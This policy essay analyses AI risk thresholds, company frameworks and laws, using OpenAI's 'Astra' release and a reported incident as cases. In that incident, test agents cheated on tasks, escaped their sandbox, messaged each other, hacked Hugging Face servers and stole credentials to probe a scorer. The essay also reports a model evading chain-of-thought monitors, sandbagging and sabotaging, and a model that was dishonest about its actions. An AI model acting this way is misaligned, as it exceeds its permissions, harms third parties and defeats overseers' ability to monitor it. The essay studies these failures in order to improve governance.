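Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, if a model reaches the High threshold for cyber, the company must protect it from theft during development and install safeguards against misuse before release. Before employees use the model on a large scale, the company must also guard against it acting on its own. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security standards that such a model needs.

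A developer can cancel a release in a day, but securing its servers may take months, so that work has to start before the model reaches the trigger. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google sped up its safeguards after Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, because a later version might reach the full threshold within months.

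Stopping a model that is already running takes time too. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff should get an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting worrying behaviour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the work. A model could therefore keep running for about an hour after the behaviour is detected. The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) reported that by November OpenAI had built a control room that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This shortens only the delay after someone decides to stop the model.

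For larger decisions, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. A committee of the board oversees the result, and nobody outside the company has a vote.

Governments have only started to claim a role in decisions about developing and releasing AI models. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that American officials are asking developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release, under a framework the White House doesn't plan to publish. Florida has gone further. Its attorney general has sued OpenAI and asked a court for a preliminary injunction, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). His demands include a ban on developing new models without additional safeguards. If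 the court agreed, it could stop OpenAI from training a model that the company's own leadership had approved.

### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI's rule requiring it to halt development stayed hypothetical for more than a year. The company had no Critical models when it wrote the rule, and it expected to update its framework before it had one.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical for cyber. It paused only the internal activities that didn't yet meet new, stricter security requirements, and it began monitoring everything Astra did with tools, including during training and testing.

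On 18 August OpenAI described a wider slowdown, prompted partly by another of its models breaking into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some Astra training met the new requirements and continued, while a significant number of other tasks waited for engineers to move them to more secure systems. The monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computation needed to run the models it covered.

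OpenAI also promised to change the framework itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the framework, which dated mostly from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model that broke into Hugging Face had been running without this monitoring because the company had underestimated the model.

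The large training run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached Critical. The evidence was strong, because Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks, which GPT-5.5 had failed to do in April. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, so it could release the model.

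OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, at first limiting its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them to more people who defend computer systems, while everyone else would get a version that refuses such work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards could interrupt harmless tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

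### Whether OpenAI kept its commitment

On a literal reading of the framework, OpenAI should have halted all further development of Astra once the model reached Critical, but it never did. The company has a reasonable defence. Until 1 September it knew only that it couldn't rule Critical out, and by then it had introduced the stricter requirements. The framework also requires the halt only until OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards. In its September announcement, OpenAI did say that the safeguards had to stop malicious users and contain a model that takes unauthorised actions.

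But this defence shows how little the clause demanded. OpenAI decided what the safeguards had to do, tested them and declared them sufficient, all within 25 days of its first warning. Writing down a standard isn't quite enough, because the framework separately requires safeguards to minimise the risk during development, but OpenAI also judges whether they meet that requirement.

The test results show improvement, but they don't establish whether the safeguards were good enough. In a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. The share that got through fell from 41 to 8.5 percent, about a fifth of the earlier share. If Astra's help is more than five times as valuable to an attacker as Sol's, these refusals alone would leave the risk higher than before. OpenAI has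 other safeguards, such as classifiers that look for misuse and stricter limits for suspicious accounts, but it would need to estimate the combined effect of all its safeguards to show that the risk had fallen.

Astra also behaved better on its own. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. When testers told Astra to evade them, it could deliberately do badly on a test without getting caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage unnoticed.

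OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but "sufficiently minimize" has no figure attached, so an outsider can't tell which results would have stopped the release. The framework doesn't specify whether an 80 percent refusal rate would have been too low, or whether OpenAI would have held back a model that evaded the monitors without instructions to do so.

### What became of the rewritten framework

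OpenAI has since described parts of a different approach. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI also committed to training its most advanced models without live internet access.

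However, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by the end of November. The old requirement to halt at Critical didn't stop a Critical model from reaching the public, and no new rule seems to have replaced it to explain when such a model may be released.

One clear advantage of the new approach is that a review at every stage can stop a model that behaves badly but is too weak to reach a capability trigger. OpenAI made two such decisions in September, neither of which depended on a capability threshold. It halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them exploited a flaw in network settings to reach an outside chatbot. ITHome reports that the halt lasted 11 days. OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes acted without permission.

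These halts are evidence that the company will accept some delay for safety, but weaker evidence that it would hold back a profitable model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, since users wouldn't have liked the model. Holding back a model that was popular with customers and useful to criminals would be a harder test. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*, welcomed the decision but wanted independent regulators to check such judgements as well.

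### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

According to Semafor, Anthropic promised in an early version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to halt the training of any model that crossed a set threshold, unless it was sure the model was safe. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Semafor reports two reasons for the change. A board member wrote that the new version allows more flexible responses than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". An executive argued that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

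The flexibility argument has some merit. Nobody can be certain that an advanced model is safe, so a company that took the old pledge literally might have had to stop permanently at the first threshold. It would then have had a strong reason to decide that its models hadn't reached that threshold. A rule the company can follow honestly may be better than a stricter one it has to reinterpret.

The argument about competitors is harder to accept as a reason for breaking a promise, because Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the pledge. People who relied on the pledge, perhaps by joining the company or by trusting it over a rival, can fairly complain that it disappeared as it was becoming hard to keep. The Seoul commitments, which Anthropic also signed, rule out developing or deploying a model whose risk no safeguard can keep below the threshold. They make no exception for a company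 with close competitors, although a company can still comply by moving its own threshold.

Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, which is better than quietly ignoring the old rule. The July 2026 version of the policy keeps the new approach. It sets out a stricter standard for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't adopt alone.

### When every developer adds only a little

OpenAI's framework allows it to take competitors into account when deciding on safeguards. One clause lets it relax a safeguard after a competitor's less careful release, under conditions such as staying more protective than the competitor. A less conspicuous part of the framework has the Safety Advisory Group consider the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and that part doesn't include the conditions.

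This reasoning can take an industry past any limit. Suppose a government wants to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack below 10 in 10,000, and the chance without AI is 5 in 10,000. Six developers each release a model that adds 1 in 10,000. Each model adds only a tenth of the limit, but together they raise the chance to 11 in 10,000.

The problem is worse if the models are interchangeable. Suppose that access to any one of five equally capable models would raise the chance of an attack from 5 to 15 in 10,000, and that access to more than one gives attackers no further help. If one developer withdrew its model, attackers would use another and the risk would stay the same. Each developer can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though the five models together have tripled the chance of an attack.

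OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its competitor wouldn't prevent this. If the competitor's safeguards stopped 50 percent of attackers, OpenAI could weaken its own from stopping 99 percent to stopping 51 percent and still meet the requirement. The decision would then depend on judging that overall risk hasn't meaningfully risen, which is easy to conclude when the competitor's model is already available to everyone.

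A regulator could avoid the problem by comparing a world with all five models to a world with none, then choosing safeguards that would keep the total risk within the limit if every developer adopted them. In the example, safeguards that cut the added risk from 10 to 4 in 10,000 would lower the total from 15 to 9. If one developer refused, attackers would use its model and the total would return to 15. The rule therefore works only if it binds every developer, which no company can arrange by itself.

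### The case against pausing alone

The same calculation supports Anthropic's worry about pausing alone. Suppose a careful developer leads the field and its next model has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Pausing would lower this to 1 percent, but a careless competitor might then take the lead with a model that has a 5 percent chance. For simplicity, this example assumes that only the leader's model matters.

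| Chance that the competitor takes the lead | Risk if the careful developer pauses | Risk if it continues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.4 percent | 2 percent |
| 25 percent | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| 50 percent | 3 percent | 2 percent |

A developer with a comfortable lead should pause, but pausing in a close race may make things worse. Anthropic's policy makes roughly this exception for close races. The exception is sensible if the estimates behind it are honest, but Anthropic itself estimates its lead, how careful it is and how careless its competitors are, and every developer is likely to think that it is the careful one.

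The table also treats the competitor's behaviour as fixed, when a pause might change it. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the blogger thezvi argued in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic, whose Opus 5.5 model was already ahead, could hold back new versions of its strongest models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or somebody else caught up. Anthropic would risk little because it could resume releases as soon as either happened. This is also an if-then commitment, but the trigger is a competitor's release instead of a model's capability. It might slow releases without a new law, though it would do less to slow training, which outsiders can't see.

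### What the law adds

Three sets of rules now make parts of these voluntary policies mandatory. They differ in how much they require beyond what a developer has already promised.

| Rules | Who sets the threshold | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, which must justify it | Go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
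| New York's amended RAISE Act | The developer | Much the same as in California, from January 2027 |

The EU Code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. A signatory normally defines measurable tiers of risk, based at least partly on capabilities and including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. It must allow a safety margin and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead. This is closer to a legal duty to stop than anything in the American laws, but the company still defines "acceptable". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample based mainly on the Code, has placeholder sections for developers to fill in.

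Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta declined to sign the Code, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, follow it, and make no materially false statements about their compliance. The law defines catastrophe but sets no capability or probability at which a developer must stop. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to be audited. The fine for a violation is up to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just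 above the revenue cutoff and far less for the leading developers.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a company that ignores its published framework, whereas a company that ignored a voluntary policy risked only its reputation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

Developers can avoid much of this risk by promising less. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so California can enforce a promise only while it remains in the framework. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge.

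A company can also keep its most demanding promises out of the document it writes to comply with the law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. It said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices beyond what the law requires. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models and, for some risks, models used internally. The order to halt development applies much earlier, so it may well be one of the promises that California can't enforce.

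New York came closer to setting its own standard. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" isn't a numerical threshold, but a court could have interpreted it independently of the company's framework. The amended act largely follows California's approach instead.

These rules all depend on someone finding out what a developer has done. OpenAI's models accessed four Australian government websites without authorisation, and the government learned of a June breach only in September, through an email to a public mailbox.

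### Whether a number would have held better

Experience in other industries suggests that replacing phrases such as "sufficiently minimize" with a numerical limit on harm helps only under certain conditions. A company that had promised to keep the chance of a severe cyberattack below 1 in 5,000 a year would have had to publish an estimate before releasing Astra, and critics could have disputed its inputs. But the company could have skewed the estimate to meet the limit, or abandoned the limit as easily as Anthropic abandoned its pledge.

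Aviation has some of the strictest numerical safety limits, but American regulators still let a dangerous aircraft fly. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fault behind the accident could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The estimate assumed a fleet of about 4,800 aircraft flying for 45 years. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, that is about one crash per 43 million flight hours, more than 20 times the limit of one per billion flight hours for a single kind of failure. The agency warned pilots about the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, and the two accidents killed 346 people.

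The regulator believed its risk estimate and still chose to wait. The costs of grounding the aircraft were certain and immediate, while the next crash was only a probability. An AI developer with a finished model faces much the same temptation. But the agency could act without Boeing's agreement, and after the second crash it grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had a similar power under the AI Act. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and can fine a provider that refuses. But no regulator can recall every copy of a model whose weights are public.

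Air pollution is a more encouraging example. European law limited the average concentration of nitrogen dioxide in the air to 40 micrograms per cubic metre from 2010, and many British cities exceeded it for years. The environmental charity ClientEarth sued the government, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ordered ministers to produce a new plan. The charity won further cases in 2016 and 2018. Enforcing the limit took repeated lawsuits, and meanwhile people breathed air that exceeded it. But the government couldn't argue that the air was clean, because anybody could check the measurements from the monitoring stations.

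The pollution limit held better because an outsider could measure the air and take the result to a judge. But it limits a concentration, so it resembles a capability trigger more than a limit on deaths. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a legal rule tied to a test that independent evaluators can run, such as having a model carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. A numerical limit on harm could still help decide where to set that trigger, but it would probably work less well as the rule a court enforces, because each side could hire experts whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

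### Red lines and common thresholds

Some campaigners would rather prohibit the worst possibilities outright. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including several Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree on properly enforced international prohibitions by the end of 2026. Possible red lines include letting AI launch nuclear weapons and releasing systems that can copy themselves without permission.

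A red line is stricter than a capability trigger. A developer whose model reaches a trigger may continue once it has the right safeguards, but a developer whose model reaches a red line must stop. Red lines are therefore close to non-compensable limits. They work best for particular uses, such as AI in nuclear command, because a government that promises to prohibit one knows exactly what it has promised. A red line around a capability needs wording as careful as a trigger's, because someone still has to decide, for example, when a system can copy itself and how much human help is allowed.

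Companies have moved towards common thresholds instead. In late November, according to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI called for shared capability levels, partly so that careful companies wouldn't lose business to careless ones. It also wants limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. It said it would rather give up superintelligence than risk people losing control of the future. That sounds like a non-compensable limit, although the limits on intelligence that OpenAI proposes could rise as safety improves.

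Common thresholds would help with the problem of interchangeable models, because all five developers in the earlier example would need safeguards at the same point. They would also make it harder for a company to drop a category of risk on its own, as Anthropic did with cyber. But if every company has to agree, the least cautious one strongly influences where the thresholds are set.

Who runs the scheme also matters. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The White House and several companies have published a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation that is in many ways a positive step but leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

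Newman and colleagues would not count a body funded almost entirely by the largest developers as independent. They want governments, academics and civil society groups to help set the thresholds as well as check them, and they want safety margins to allow for uncertainty. Their recommendations cover eight kinds of risk, including discrimination and economic disruption, so agreement on all of them could take years. Starting with cyber and biological risks would be quicker, because companies already have triggers for them and outside evaluators already run tests. A government could write a common threshold for each into law, make an independent body responsible for the tests, and give a regulator the power to stop a release.

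## Risks that neither kind of threshold captures

Even a common threshold backed by a regulator would miss some harms. A harm limit works only if people can count the harm, estimate its probability, and attribute it to a developer. A capability trigger works only if a capability appears before the harm and largely determines whether it happens. The table checks several harms against these conditions, starting with one that mostly meets them.

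| Harm | Countable? | Probability? | Attributable? | Does a capability largely determine it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a model to hold large companies to ransom | Yes, in dollars | Roughly | Sometimes | Mostly |
| A model breaks into a company during a test | Partly | Not in advance | Usually | No |
| People lose control of AI systems | Not the worst outcome | No | Perhaps not | Only in part |
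| Criminals use models for many small frauds | Only as a total | Roughly | Rarely | No |
| AI concentrates power in a few hands | No agreed unit | No | Partly | No |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The set included 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, some of which may be impossible.

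Each copy of a model worked as an *agent*, using software tools to complete its task over many steps. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck escaped their isolated test environment through a shared service that supplied software packages. They used the same service to leave each other messages. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt count about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents joined even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

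The incident caused real harm, but the total was hard to estimate. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. An earlier AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), reported that no customer data was stolen, but OpenAI's report describes an agent downloading a large private file from a user's account.

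Attribution also took several days. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection after an alert on its own network led it to credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. If a criminal had run a copy of a published model, investigators might have had no such records to compare.

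This falls far below every limit on harm in current law or company policy. Nobody died, and the damage was probably far less than the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53. The three outside researchers used about $400,000 of computation on their investigation alone. Even if the whole clean-up cost 100 times as much, that would be $40 million, or 4 percent of California's threshold.

### The level OpenAI had assigned

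On 9 July, two days before the break-in, OpenAI published its rating of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. It rated Sol High for cyber but not Critical, because in tests the model could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. The other model, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a rating for it.

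OpenAI requires a safeguard against a High model acting on its own only when the model is in large-scale internal use. Few employees used the internal model, but the tests launched tens of thousands of agents across several models, and it is unclear from the wording whether that counts as large-scale use. OpenAI had already argued in February that the safeguard was required only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, now says that the model that hacked Hugging Face clearly could do so.

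Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that several experts believe the models had reached the Critical threshold. Johnson thought a plain reading of the framework supported this, since the agents had worked for a weekend without help and combined several unknown flaws. He also thought it could be disputed, because the framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the agents might not have exploited the most severe kind. OpenAI didn't answer when Nolan asked whether the models met the standard.

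OpenAI's own technical report strengthens the experts' case. It concludes that agents working together can successfully attack "hardened production environments", which is close to what Sol had failed to do in testing. Both can be true if the rating describes one agent and the attack took hundreds, but then the rating should have covered agents working together.

The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that was meant to show how capable they were. Even a perfectly worded trigger would have come too late to prevent the attack if it depended on the result of that test.

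### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model can do when it tries. A tendency is how often it does something that nobody asked for. The number of unauthorised break-ins depends on both:

Break-ins = number of runs × share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose one model tries to break into a system in 1 of every 1,000 runs and succeeds in 60 percent of its attempts, while another tries in 1 of every 10 runs and succeeds in 20 percent. A capability trigger would rank the first model as more dangerous because it is more skilled, but over 10,000 runs the first would break into six systems on average and the second into 200.

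OpenAI's follow-up experiments suggest that a model's tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. Those changes don't remove the model's hacking skill, which a criminal could still try to use. The internal model was about the same size as Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents.

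The agents' reasons for attacking had little to do with skill either. Most had already obtained the answers to their tasks by cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked, because they expected it to check how they had obtained the answers. The scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't help them.

The GPT-5.6 system card had warned that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user wanted in coding tasks, though still rarely. This finding did not affect Sol's cyber rating.

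Capability triggers work better for misuse than for harm that comes from a model's own tendencies, because in misuse a criminal supplies the intention. They still put an upper bound on the harm a model's tendencies can cause, since a model that can't hack won't break into anything, however badly it behaves. Once a model can hack, its tendencies matter a great deal, and rare tendencies are hard to measure. If customers run a model a million times a day and it misbehaves once in 100,000 runs, it will cause an average of ten incidents a day. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 runs without an incident.

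Those runs would also have to resemble real use. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent hesitated because an action seemed unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Testing each agent separately would have shown only the hesitation.

### Losing control

In a serious loss of control, AI systems would act against people's wishes and nobody would have a reliable way to stop them. The Hugging Face attack was a small, brief version of this. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the internal model's family by 23 July, apart from one copy that it found and shut down six days later. There are no recorded larger cases, so their frequency can't be calculated from past events.

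The worst outcome, human extinction, also has no agreed value. At the American government's figure of $14.2 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people would cost about $114 quadrillion, roughly 1,000 times the world's annual output. A 1 in a million chance of this would therefore cost $114 billion. If the calculation also includes everyone who would be born over the next 1,000 years, at the present rate of about 130 million a year, the cost rises to about $2 trillion. A release worth $500 billion would pass the net-benefit rule if only people alive today count and fail it if future people count too, and safety engineers can't settle which people to count.

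A non-compensable limit avoids putting a price on extinction but still requires an estimate of its probability. Jackson and colleagues restrict their work on risk modeling to catastrophic misuse and only some kinds of loss of control. They describe one attempt to go further, in which Wisakanto and colleagues place risks in broad bands instead of giving exact probabilities. Assessors work forwards from a system's features to possible harms and backwards from harms to the features that would enable them, which is a good way to find dangers that nobody had listed. But a band is only useful for enforcing a limit if someone can show that the true risk lies inside it.

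Damage may also come long after the event that made it unavoidable. If a model secretly copied itself to outside servers and caused no harm for two years, a yearly limit on deaths would not be exceeded until it was too late to act. The July incident included a modest example of delay. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had stolen and left in OpenAI's systems, and used it to regain administrator access. The resulting damage would be difficult to attribute to one model or the other.

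Capability triggers address loss of control somewhat better than harm limits do. A developer can reasonably rule out a serious loss of control if its model can't evade monitoring, work alone for long or copy itself. That argument gets weaker as models improve, and a trigger can't show whether a model with all three abilities will use them.

### Harms without a single large incident

Suppose criminals use AI to commit two million frauds in a year and take $600 each time. The total is $1.2 billion, but no single incident comes near SB 53's figure. A yearly limit would cover the total, but the harm would still be hard to attribute, because a victim can't tell which company's model produced a convincing phone call, and the criminals may have used models from several companies. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-assisted scams are well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe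 they are remains limited.

A capability trigger would be no better, because the relevant skill is persuasive writing or speech, which chatbots have had for years and most of their customers use honestly. It may be more practical to put the duty on whoever can count the losses. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most people tricked into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The firms know exactly what fraud costs them and have a reason to prevent it, whether or not AI was involved.

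It is harder to set a limit on concentration of power because people don't agree on how to measure it. A government might use AI to replace the officials, police officers and soldiers whose cooperation it now needs. Each replacement could be legal and save money, and nobody would have to die. The capability required is doing ordinary jobs well, which is also the main reason people want AI.

Competition law has at least one numerical threshold for economic power. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, regulators add up the squares of companies' market shares and treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Five AI developers with 20 percent each would score 2,000. If two of them merged, the score would rise to 2,800, and regulators would presume that the merger was harmful. This threshold restricts the state of a market, so it is neither a harm limit nor a capability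 trigger. It could restrain a dominant developer, but it can't detect a government that is using five competing models to escape accountability to its voters.

### Risk that changes after approval

A developer tests a model at one point in time, but people then use it in changing circumstances. OpenAI conceded in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that no benchmark threshold can cover everything people might do with a model or every tool they might connect to it. Jackson and colleagues prefer to assess the whole system, including its tools and the software around it. That helps at the time of the assessment, but a customer can connect a new tool later. If the developer has published the weights, a customer can also remove the safeguards.

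Running many copies together can matter even more. Suppose an attack requires four unknown flaws, and one agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding each. Its chance of finding all four is 1 in a trillion. If 1,200 agents search separately and share what they find, the group has about a 70 percent chance of finding any given flaw and about a 24 percent chance of finding all four. Real agents of the same model would tend to miss the same flaws, so the gain would be smaller. Even so, Wijk and colleagues found that agents working together reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

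Defences can also weaken elsewhere. If hospitals cut their security budgets and the success rate of attacks on them rises from 2 to 4 percent, an unchanged model may do twice as much damage. A capability trigger wouldn't detect this change, but a harm limit would if somebody recalculated the estimate. A regulator could require a new estimate every year and whenever a developer adds a major tool or greatly increases the number of copies of the model that can work together. The new estimate may come too late if the developer has already published the model's weights.

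### What carbon budgets have that AI lacks

Climate damage is also delayed, spread out and hard to attribute. Governments can still tie a single power station to a limit, because warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated about 0.45 °C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes. For a two-in-three chance of staying below 2 °C, the limit WBGU chose as its guardrail, the world could emit about 1,150 billion tonnes from the start of 2020.

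A coal plant that emits 5 million tonnes a year for 40 years uses 200 million tonnes of that budget, or about 1 part in 5,750. Officials can measure what each plant uses without proving that it caused a particular flood, though they still have to argue over who gets which share.

AI risk has no unit equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide. Training compute can be counted, but the same amount can produce a chess program or a model skilled at hacking. Capability scores can't be added together, since two models that each score 150 are not as dangerous as one that scores 300, and may be no more dangerous than one that scores 150. The harm from a model also depends on its users and their targets, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide has nearly the same effect whoever emits it.

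The nearest substitute might be a budget for incidents. Suppose a regulator allowed the industry ten unauthorised break-ins by AI agents a year, and developers ran ten billion agent tasks. Developers would have to keep the rate no higher than one in a billion, and halve it if they doubled the number of tasks. This would tie the everyday business decision of how many agents to run to a fixed limit. But nobody knows how many incidents like the one at Hugging Face to expect before one that kills people, whereas climate scientists can convert tonnes of emissions into degrees of warming.

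### Stopping when a model misbehaves

A *behavioural trigger* requires a response to what a model has done, however capable the model is. One example is OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts, which the company can apply without forecasting the damage or putting a value on it.

The events before the attack are good evidence for having such a rule. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the package service as a message board and a route into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause it if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably a little generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring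 with knowledge of the incident.

The main drawback of a behavioural trigger is false alarms. If a developer monitors a million runs a day and the system wrongly flags 1 in 10,000, staff receive 100 false alarms a day. At 30 minutes each, checking them takes 50 hours of work, and tired staff may start dismissing real alarms. The trigger also fails if the model can hide what it is doing, as Astra sometimes could when testers told it to. It responds only after the misbehaviour has begun, so it is much more useful against a gradual break-in than against a single irreversible act.

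### Counting near misses

The 27 June alert was one of several missed chances. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the package service, but the tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

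METR wants companies to log such events systematically and investigate the worst, ideally with independent researchers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI asks California to adopt part of what METR wants by amending SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

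The number of near misses alone is a poor measure of risk, because the company that looks hardest will find the most. Even a complete count is weak evidence about catastrophes. If 50 near misses have led to no disaster, the share that would do so could still be as high as about 6 percent. Companies may also stop looking if a high count leads to punishment. Wijk and colleagues admit that they had this in mind while drafting their report, since harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting investigators. American aviation regulators address this problem by generally waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations. An AI regulator could do the same and respond to a rising rate of near misses with an investigation rather than a fine.

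### Limiting the conditions of use

Developers can also limit how many agents run at once, how long they work, what they can access and whether they share passwords. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when allowed to reason for longer, and many of them shared a login for the package service. Separate logins and a cap on reasoning would probably have made the attack less likely, even if the models had been just as capable and badly behaved. Auditors can check such conditions directly, which makes them easier to enforce than a limit on harm.

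But the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't supposed to have internet access or communicate with each other. OpenAI had set suitable limits, and the agents broke them. A condition therefore has to describe what agents are unable to do, rather than what they are told not to do, and somebody has to keep testing it with models at least as capable as the ones it constrains. For released models, strict conditions also remove much of what customers pay for, such as agents that can browse the web or work overnight.

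### Safety cases

A safety case can combine all this evidence to support one claim, such as "these agents can't attack anyone outside the company". One argument might be that the agents lack the skill, and another that they rarely try, that the test environment would contain them, and that monitors would catch them in time. Each part needs its own evidence, and a critic can challenge the weakest part.

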